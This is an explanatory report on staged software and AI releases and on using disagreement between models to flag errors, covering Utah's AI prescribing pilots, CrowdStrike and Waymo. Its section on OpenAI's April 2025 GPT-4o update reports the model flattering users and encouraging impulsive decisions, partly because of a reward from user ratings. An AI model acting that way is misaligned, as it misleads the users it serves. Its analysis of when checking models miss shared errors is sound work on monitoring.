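An operator who waits for the end of a stage may let a harmful model run for days after the evidence is clear. Checking every day or every hour can reveal the harm sooner, but it makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. A standard test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the two versions are equally good, provided the analyst runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Each extra look gives random variation another chance to trigger a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly checked results with tests meant for a single use.

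A stopping rule corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The simplest version divides the 5% among the planned looks, for example 0.5% for each of ten. This keeps the total within 5% but is stricter than necessary, because successive looks share most of their data. The team also has to decide on the number of looks beforehand.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a more flexible rule from Uber. It divides how well the data fit a range of possible differences between the versions by how well they fit no difference. If there is no difference, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt. The gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. So if the operator stops the release when the ratio reaches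 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone looks.

Uber's example release goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, spending a day at each stage. In the first four stages, an equally large control group keeps the old version. At 100% there is no control group, so later harm is much harder to attribute to the release. Zhao and colleagues also consider widening only once there is enough data to detect a harm of a chosen size, or once the estimated risk is low enough. These rules seem better suited to high-stakes uses than a fixed timetable, because a day with little data shouldn't count as a successful stage.

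The guarantee depends on its assumptions. When Zhao and colleagues checked a week of real data every hour, the basic test raised too many false alarms because it treated repeated visits by the same user as independent. Accounting for each user's visits together brought the false alarm rate below 5%. Patients with several scans would cause the same problem.

Recent work is divided on how well such rules carry over to deployed models. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers them promising for monitoring systems whose true outcomes arrive late. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found that, on real streams of forecasts, one family of these detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested, because the data violated the detectors' assumptions. The paper recommends counting alarms on data known to be clean before relying on any guarantee.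 An operator could do this during a silent trial.

A test that limits false alarms can still miss harm. Many tests compare only averages, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged while a few viewers wait far longer, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays. Similarly, a hospital model could speed up most readings by a minute but leave a few urgent scans unread for hours. Lindon and colleagues also add a rule for ending a test without an alarm once any remaining difference is very likely too small to matter. Without such a rule, a test of a harmless change might never finish.

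### Who goes first

These calculations all assume that the people in the early stages resemble those who come later. The best way to ensure this is to choose them at random from everyone who will eventually use the model. Early results then apply to the whole population, at least for that period. Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, distinguish the first small stages, which limit risk, from the stage at 50%, which gives the most precise estimate of the effect. Their scheme allows changes to the product during the small stages but none after the 50% stage. Even after a small change, a retrained machine-learning model may fail on different cases, so its count of clean cases should start again from zero.

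Releasing by place is often more practical. A hospital can train its staff together, and testing within one city keeps most interactions between users inside the test area, which reduces the problem of one user's treatment affecting another. But results from one place may not hold elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can be risky to extend to all of them. The kidney model in Toronto failed because of an image format. If its release had begun at a hospital with the old format, it would have gone well until it reached one with the new format. Ten thousand scans from one hospital are therefore weaker evidence about other hospitals than ten thousand scans from twenty hospitals.

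Starting with easy or low-risk cases protects the people who have the most to lose. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), which concerns rules for logging in to company systems, scores release plans partly on whether they do this. A good plan starts with test accounts, IT staff and low-risk departments, and a plan loses 35 of 100 points if it puts a high-impact group first without justification. However, early success on easy cases is weak evidence of how a system will perform on hard ones. If a bleeding detector starts with young patients, whose scans contain few of the calcium deposits that caused false alarms at Esbjerg, its false-alarm rate will probably rise when older patients join. The operator should therefore treat each harder group as a new first stage.

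Trusted users, such as employees and volunteers, are good at finding obvious faults and more likely to report them. But they are also the least representative group, because they tend to be skilled and may work around an error that would mislead someone else. *Mobile App Rewrites via Dual Boot* (2026) describes a company that moved users to a rewritten app in waves of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. The company separately tracked volunteers, new users who got the new app automatically, and users who switched back. Counting only the people who stayed with the new app would have excluded many of those with the worst experiences. The company also kept a permanent group that never received the new app, so it still had a comparison after the last wave.

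In medicine, permanently withholding a better model from some patients would be hard to justify. A hospital could instead keep a random control group only until the outcomes from the last stage are known, though this would slow the release.

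## What staged releases have caught and missed

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, under a plan that reduces physicians' involvement in phases. The state has published the contract, its assessments and its dispute with the medical licensing board, so outsiders can follow much of what happened.

### How the Utah pilot works

Normally, only licensed practitioners can authorize a prescription renewal. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its own rules for the pilot, and the FDA signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The software may renew about 190 common drugs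 for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician.

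The contract has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the fact. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later made phase 1 harder to complete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and that the office must approve each move to phase 2. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* already described a per-class threshold when the pilot started, so it's unclear when the rule changed. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes. If these are the groups, the whole list needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions instead of 250.

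This is an improvement because 250 renewals of allergy and blood pressure pills no longer permit renewals of blood thinners. But the groups are still broad. The cardiovascular class originally included both amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. If a drug accounts for only five of a group's 250 clean renewals, those 250 would show very little about it.

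### What 91% agreement means

In May the state released a datasheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages, shown below as counts per 1,000 requests.

| | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |

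The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, which doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was wrong. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Across all requests, the physicians and the software agreed about 85% of the time.

An escalation is a kind of warning, so it can be measured by precision and recall. Its precision was 69%. Its recall was 75% (193 of 258), assuming that every case in which the physician wanted more information should have triggered an escalation.

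Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure of 97%, which counts every renewal that either of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve. The two figures imply that the second physician accepted about two-thirds of them.

That method can only raise the figure, because the second physician apparently didn't re-read the cases the first had accepted. The second dismissed the first's objections to 6% of the recommendations. If the two were equally strict, the second would also have objected to another 6% that the first had accepted. The acceptance rate would then be about 85% if a renewal needs both physicians' approval, compared with 97% if it needs only one.

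On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other on about 88% of cases. This fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. The result is encouraging, but it only compares the software with a single reviewer's judgment, and nobody has checked how often that judgment was right.

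The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to reach phase 2. The state has started an independent review. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the 91% would have an uncertainty range of about 86% to 94%.

Reviewers in phase 1 checked recommendations the software had already made, so it was not a silent trial either. Doctronic could have asked some physicians to decide on the same requests without seeing the software's answer. Its proposal to the state relied instead on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medication.

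### Errors that physician and software share

The reviewers judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, the software and the physician may both approve the renewal, and their shared error counts as agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected but don't reliably show blood test results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. It acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

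The office still decided not to require health records. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and let them refuse both. It pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with just as little information. Requiring records could also exclude many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider, and they may be the people the service helps most.

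Those points are reasonable, but the memo's other main argument is weaker. It claims that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes requiring recent blood tests for four drugs still on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

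Agreement with a physician also doesn't measure patient outcomes. Doctronic must report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but the contract schedules a systematic review of clinical outcomes only once a year, in phase 3. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

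### The board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that people who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". Five months of agreement rates can't settle that concern, because the harm would take longer to appear.

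The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase 1. This is a good answer for phase 1, but it doesn't address the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The response also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the members present on May 21 then unanimously ratified the board's letter. A month later, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

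The dispute did change the pilot. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticized particular drugs on the list, and the office responded with a memo that proposed removing flecainide and screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Several Utah clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it.

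Physicians who read a published list found a serious weakness that the agreement rate hadn't shown. The staged release helped because a physician was still checking every prescription during the argument.

### What changes after phase 1

The protection weakens quickly in the later phases. At the five-month rates, 1,000 requests lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither physician found appropriate. In phase 1, a physician can stop those 22 before the pharmacy receives them. In phase 2, reviewers find them only after the prescriptions have gone out. In phase 3, a 10% sample would contain about two of them. The contract calls for review of every decision in phase 2, but Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a 10% sample, which would be much weaker.

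The software may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers found it too cautious. About 87 of every 1,000 requests fall into that category, so the gain in convenience could be large. The state, however, called the software's caution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. If the company does make such a change, the count of reviewed cases should restart. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who fears that companies will significantly change an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

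After seven months, the pilot was still in phase 1. Its first term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

### A stricter test for acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes them as potentially leading to care without human review. One lets software from Nolla Health diagnose acne in adults and issue a first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) gives the patient numbers, and the state's FAQ lists the conditions for advancing.

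| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 existing medicines | Diagnose milder acne and prescribe treatments for the skin |
| Review before the pharmacy receives the prescription | One physician, 250 prescriptions per medication group | Two physicians, first 100 patients |
| Review of every decision afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Final phase | 5–10% sample each month | Sample of at least 10% each month |
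| Pass mark for leaving the first phase | None in the contract | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a rule that forces the software to block or escalate a case, for example if the patient is pregnant or the acne is severe. Nolla's software has a harder task than Doctronic's, but the drugs it can prescribe are much safer, and it can't prescribe pills.

Nolla's terms are better in one important respect, because they define failure in advance. By that standard, Doctronic's 91% would fail and its 97% would pass. Since every Nolla prescription has two reviewers, the state should also decide in advance how to count cases where the reviewers disagree.

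The size of the first stage also matters. Software with a true agreement rate of 91% would reach 95% agreement about one time in ten over 100 cases, but only about one time in a thousand over 500. The FAQ mentions "hundreds of cases", which doesn't fit well with a first stage of 100 patients.

The hard-stop condition is weaker than it sounds because only some patients trigger a hard stop. If 20 of the first 100 patients should be blocked and the software blocks all 20, it could still have a miss rate of up to 14%. The terms partly compensate by requiring Nolla to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, after which physicians automatically go back to reviewing every prescription.

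### An update that went to everyone at once

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file without staging the release. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the file made computers crash. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (July 2024). By then, Microsoft estimates, the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines. Withdrawing it didn't repair them, and staff had to fix many by hand.

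CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Configuration files skipped this process because they carry information about new attacks and need to arrive quickly. To check the new file, the company relied on automated checks and the success of four earlier files of the same type. Its root cause analysis later found that the new file used a 21st data field, but the program supplied only 20. The earlier files had never tested that field, so their success did not show that using it was safe.

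Staging would almost certainly have helped here. The crashes were immediate and obvious, so a first stage of 1% would have revealed the fault within minutes. At the same crash rate, it would have disabled roughly 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files too. A short delay leaves some customers exposed to new attacks for longer, but for most files an hour's delay seems worth the added risk.

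### A small live test that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI ran a small A/B test with users before updating GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company's account, describes how the update flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including by validating doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Users who tried the new version in the test seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

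The release began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

A larger or longer test would probably not have helped, because people often like flattery. More users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update, which was the wrong thing to measure. The preference for flattery had also affected the training, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The testers' vague unease turned out to be the better signal. OpenAI said it would treat such behavior problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the test figures look good.

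### Stages by road and by user

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, staged its service by type of road. It opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, after years on city streets. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

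Waymo's main safety figure would not have revealed this problem, because it measures injury crashes. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 82% fewer of these than comparable human drivers would have had. By Waymo's account, the cars in the closure hit nothing and injured nobody, so they would not have added to the count. Freeway service had been running for about a year by then, so detection was slow if the fault had been there from the start. Separating freeways from city streets didn't prevent the failure, but it let Waymo roll back only part of its service. If Waymo had treated all roads as one service, it might have had to choose between stopping every car and leaving the faulty ones on the freeway.

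In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that redirect some requests to a weaker model.

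This stage was meant to give defenders a head start of about two months. Anthropic worried most about misuse, but carefully chosen organizations are the least likely to misuse a model. Little sign of misuse in the first stage was therefore weak evidence about what the public would do with a similar model. To prevent or detect misuse by the public, Anthropic depended on its new safeguards and on what it could see after the June release.

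### The missing comparison

None of these cases includes a comparable release without stages, so they can't show how much harm staging prevents. The figure of 85,000 machines in the CrowdStrike example was calculated rather than observed. It's also hard to separate the effect of staging from the effects of other safeguards. Utah's pilot had a restricted drug list, public documents and a skeptical licensing board, and any of these might have kept patients safe without the phases.

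The public cases are also a skewed sample. Companies seldom publish an account of a bad update they stopped at 1% of users, while a failure that reaches everyone becomes news, so public cases probably understate how often staging works. However, some staged releases look more successful than they were because nobody noticed the harm they caused.

Utah could produce better evidence fairly easily. Its medication groups move to phase 2 separately, so the office could randomize the order among groups with similar risks. Independent physicians could then review renewals from groups in both phases, without knowing which phase each came from. But to detect a rise in inappropriate renewals from 2% to 3% with 80% probability, they would have to read about 3,800 renewals from each phase.

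## What a disagreement between models shows

A staged release works only if someone notices the failures, and in Utah that required a physician to read every prescription. A checking model can look for failures with less human work, because it can run on every case from the first day and a person needs to review only the cases where it disagrees with the model it checks. How useful its warnings are depends first on what counts as a disagreement.

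### Measuring disagreement

For a yes/no output, two models disagree when one gives yes and the other gives no. This measure is crude because it ignores the underlying scores. With a threshold of 50%, scores of 49% and 51% count as disagreement, while 51% and 99% count as agreement. An operator who can see the scores can compare them directly and raise a warning only when they differ by at least, say, 30 percentage points.

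With many classes and several models, the simplest measure is the share of models that choose the most common answer. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use vote entropy, which also reflects how the other votes are spread:

vote entropy = −Σ (*r* × log *r*) / log *K*

Here *r* is the share of models that vote for a class, *K* is the number of classes, and the sum covers every class with at least one vote. Vote entropy is 0 if all models agree and 1 if the votes are spread evenly over all classes. If there are ten classes and eight models split evenly between "cat" and "dog", vote entropy is 0.30. Free-text answers need an extra step, because two models can word the same answer differently. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats two answers to a math problem as the same if they are algebraically equal.

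When two models each output a number, such as a steering angle, their disagreement is the absolute difference |*a* − *b*|, and the system issues a warning if this exceeds a threshold. If one model steers 2° left and the other 5° left, they differ by 3°. That difference may be harmless in a parking lot but dangerous on a freeway, so the threshold should depend on speed. With more than two models, engineers can use the standard deviation of the outputs.

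Other models outline a region of an image, such as a tumor. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

|A| and |B| are the numbers of pixels inside each outline, and |A ∩ B| is the number inside both. Identical outlines score 1 and separate ones score 0. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels score 0.8, so their disagreement is 0.2. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, use five models and average the score over all ten pairs. The Dice score is strict with small objects. Moving an outline by one pixel barely changes the score for a liver but can halve it for a tiny lesion.

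### The argument for a warning

The case for acting on disagreement has four premises:

1. The question has one right answer, so at least one of two differing models is wrong.
2. The models err on different cases, so most errors lead to a difference.
3. A reviewer can find out in time which model is right.
4. The reviews are affordable, because warnings are few enough and enough of them point to real errors.

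If all four conditions hold, a hospital can catch most of its primary model's errors without knowing any correct answers in advance. Bleeding detection fits the argument fairly well, although a radiologist who re-reads the scan can still side with the wrong model. Lending fits it badly because nobody can tell on the day of the application whether the applicant will repay.

### Questions without one right answer

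Suppose a box is lying in the road. One model steers left around it and another steers right. Both are correct, yet the disagreement is large (and a car that followed the average of the two outputs would hit the box). A warning here would be a false alarm, caused by a task that has more than one correct answer.

Models can also agree on a case that people find ambiguous. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image models from three families and tested them on two sets of images that people had labeled. One set has 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by 51 people. The other has 3,572 faces, and up to ten people chose one of eight emotions for each.

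| Share of images | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| All people agreed | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| All eight models agreed | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| All models agreed but people did not | 50.4% | 33.5% |

The 5,044 photographs on which people disagreed but the models did not are less worrying than they seem. A single dissenting vote out of 51 counts as human disagreement, most of these photographs have a right answer, and the models were wrong on eight of them.

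The models were wrong on 103 of the 1,195 faces in the same category, but "wrong" here only means that they didn't match the most common human label. If six people see sadness and four see a neutral expression, eight models that all answer "sadness" count as correct, and their agreement triggers no warning that the face is ambiguous. Singh and Pakrashi blame standard training, which gives each image a single label and so doesn't show which images are ambiguous. Finding ambiguous cases therefore requires a test set with several human labels per image, because disagreement between models won't reliably reveal them.

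Two models can also disagree when neither is faulty. Models with nearly the same overall accuracy can give different outputs on the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. Two yes/no models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on 0% to 20% of cases. If they disagree on 20%, the decision for one loan applicant in five would depend on which model the bank installed.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, deliberately produced such models by training language models repeatedly from the same starting point, changing only the random seed. They kept 100 whose error rates were within 3 percentage points of the best. One task was to predict from personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. That question has a right answer, but age, job and education don't determine it, so a reviewer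 who sees only the same data can't settle it either. The disagreement still shows that the decision depends on chance events in training. The sensible response is to collect more information about the person instead of looking for the faulty model.

In the same experiments, the rule sent unstable cases to an expert, meaning those where the average output was close to the threshold or changed too much when the researchers slightly altered the input. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it missed about 40% of errors with one model, 25% with three, and 15% with all 100. This required a lot of expert review, because the rule was allowed to send up to about a third of all cases to the expert. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the expert is always right.

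### How shared errors limit recall

Let *p*₁ be the primary model's error rate, *p*₂ the checking model's, and ρ their error correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of shared errors on yes/no questions:

shared-error rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the covariance, the amount by which the actual overlap exceeds the chance overlap. If each model's result on a case is recorded as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the standard deviation of its results is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The covariance is the product of the two models' standard deviations and the correlation.

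A warning misses only the errors that the checking model shares, so

recall = 1 − (shared-error rate / *p*₁)

Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to false claims that both models accept, but the algebra holds for any yes/no error. A hospital could use it for missed bleeds by measuring both models' error rates only on scans that show bleeding.

Suppose the primary model is wrong on 5% of cases and the checking model on 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, and recall, the share of the primary model's errors that disagreement catches, is 1 − 0.5/5 = 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.218 × 0.3, or about 2.5%, of cases, and recall falls to about 51%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 cases, of which the primary model gets 500 wrong.

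| Error correlation | Shared errors | Errors caught | False warnings | Recall | Precision | Errors among agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 950 | 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 254 | 754 | 51% | 25% | 2.7% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

In the last row, the checking model makes every mistake the primary model makes, plus 500 of its own. Every warning is therefore false, and the primary model is slightly more likely to be wrong when the two models agree (5.3%) than it is overall (5%). The correlation can't go above 0.69 here because the two error rates differ. A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues measured an average of about 0.25 between the answers of different language models.

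The same correlation reduces recall more when the primary model is more accurate. If the primary model's error rate is 1% instead of 5%, a correlation of 0.3 reduces recall to about 0.5%, because 0.3 is then almost the highest possible correlation. Improving the primary model while keeping the old checking model may therefore make the warnings nearly useless, even if the correlation doesn't change.

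A checking model is much safer when it is more accurate than the primary model. If the roles are reversed, with the primary model wrong on 10% of cases and the checking model on 5%, recall is 95% for independent errors and 75% at a correlation of 0.3. Recall cannot fall below 50%, because the checking model's 500 errors can overlap with at most half of the primary model's 1,000. An operator with a better model would usually make it the primary one, unless it is too slow or too expensive, or regulators haven't approved it.

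On yes/no questions, two wrong models always give the same answer. With more classes they can disagree, for example if one labels a dog as a cat and the other as a horse. If the models disagreed in half of the 246 joint errors at a correlation of 0.3, only 123 would go unnoticed, and recall would rise from 51% to 75%. The reviewer must be prepared to reject both answers when the models disagree.

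### Why agreement is weaker evidence

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. When they agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake, and Gorbett and colleagues show that no analysis of the outputs alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

Checking whether models contradict themselves can reveal some of the errors they share, even if no one knows the right answers. Suppose two models are each asked separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and if both models do so, they share an error. But the check misses errors when the models' wrong answers are consistent. If two models share errors on ten of 100 such pairs of questions and contradict themselves on only six of those ten, the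 check misses the other four.

Gorbett and colleagues tried this on language models. On three sets of questions about short texts and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false. Contradictions alone revealed 2% to 11%. On simple factual statements, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false, so how much to trust agreement depends heavily on the task.

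Agreement between models usually makes a correct answer more likely. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven AI judges decided whether the final answers in 400 conversations were correct, and two people checked the majority verdicts. The majority was right in 99.1% of cases when the judges were unanimous and in 94.8% when they were split. These figures imply one wrong verdict among about 111 unanimous cases and 15 among about 289 split ones. Treating every split vote as a warning would have flagged 15 of the 16 errors, but it would also have sent 72% of all cases to a reviewer, and only about one in 19 of those had a wrong verdict. A system like this needs a higher threshold, such as four dissenting judges, even though it would then miss more errors.

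More agreement doesn't always mean fewer errors. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) compares 34 language models on 169 radiology questions, with and without a system that retrieves reference material. Retrieval increased agreement on 106 questions, but the majority was wrong on 11 of them. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports that training a model on its own most common answers made it more consistent but less accurate. Operators should therefore be wary of retraining models to reduce the number of warnings, because this might remove the disagreement and keep the errors.

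### Disagreement and confidence

Many models already provide a confidence score, which takes no extra computation. A second model is worth running only if it reveals errors that the score doesn't, such as a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether disagreement between language models can reveal wrong answers. They gave one model's answer to a second model and measured how low a probability the second model assigned to it. They compared this measure with the first model's own entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs. On multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's score detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's entropy.

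On trivia questions without a reference text, the first model's entropy did slightly better than the second model's score, at 0.78 against 0.75. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy, the second model's score had an AUC of 0.42 on trivia with a reference text, which is worse than chance, while the first model's entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. In all their pairs, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so some of the benefit may come simply from consulting a better model.

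Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, reach a more negative conclusion about ensembles whose output is the average of all members. For such an ensemble,

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

where the disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the members' probabilities differ from each other. Sorting cases by disagreement alone ignores the members' own doubts. The table gives an example with three models that estimate the probability of a bleed.

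| | Three estimates | Average | Disagreement | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 | 48%, 50%, 52% | 50% | 0.0005 | 0.69 |
| Scan 2 | 70%, 90%, 99% | 86% | 0.07 | 0.40 |

A reviewer with time for one scan should open scan 1, where the ensemble is only guessing. Disagreement puts scan 2 first.

Bernardino and Aparicio simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 models, with reviewers who could check 10% of cases. In all 40 settings, choosing cases by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than choosing them by the entropy of the average prediction, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The best score that used both the average and the disagreement gained at most 3.7 points over entropy. Adding models makes disagreement easier to measure, but it also averages out the individual noise that causes it, so disagreement becomes a weaker sign of whether the average is wrong. They note that real ensembles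 may have systematic shared errors that their simulation leaves out.

The two papers are compatible because they compare disagreement with different kinds of confidence. The primary model's confidence contains no information from any other model, so a checking model can add a lot. The confidence of an ensemble's average already includes every member's output, so disagreement adds less. A hospital that can see the scores of all its models should probably average them and review the cases with the lowest confidence first. But a hospital whose commercial detector gives only a yes or a no can't compute that average and has to rely on disagreement.

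One medical-imaging study seems to favor using both signals. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict when an ensemble is wrong from two numbers, which they call confidence and disagreement. They ranked cases from most to least trusted and averaged the error rate among accepted cases over all possible cutoffs. Across twelve sets of medical images, this average was 68% lower than for an ensemble with an ordinary confidence threshold.

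They examined the contribution of each part on two of the sets.

| Average error rate among accepted cases | Bleeding on head CT | COVID-19 on CT |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 3.34% | 0.58% |
| Confidence and disagreement, fixed formula | 2.82% | 0.81% |
| Confidence and disagreement, trained network | 0.89% | 0.20% |

Adding disagreement with a fixed formula improved results on one test set and worsened them on the other, and only the trained network improved both. However, the number that Nguyen Hong and colleagues call disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction. If the average on a yes/no question is 90%, this entropy is 0.33 whether the three models gave 90%, 90% and 90% or 80%, 95% and 95%. For both tasks in the table, it therefore adds no information beyond confidence, and the gain must come from something else, such as the trained network or how it weights the models.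 The rejection rates also imply that the head CT test set had only about 30 scans. DEGRE may well be a good way to decide which cases to send to a doctor, but these results don't show that the spread between models helps.

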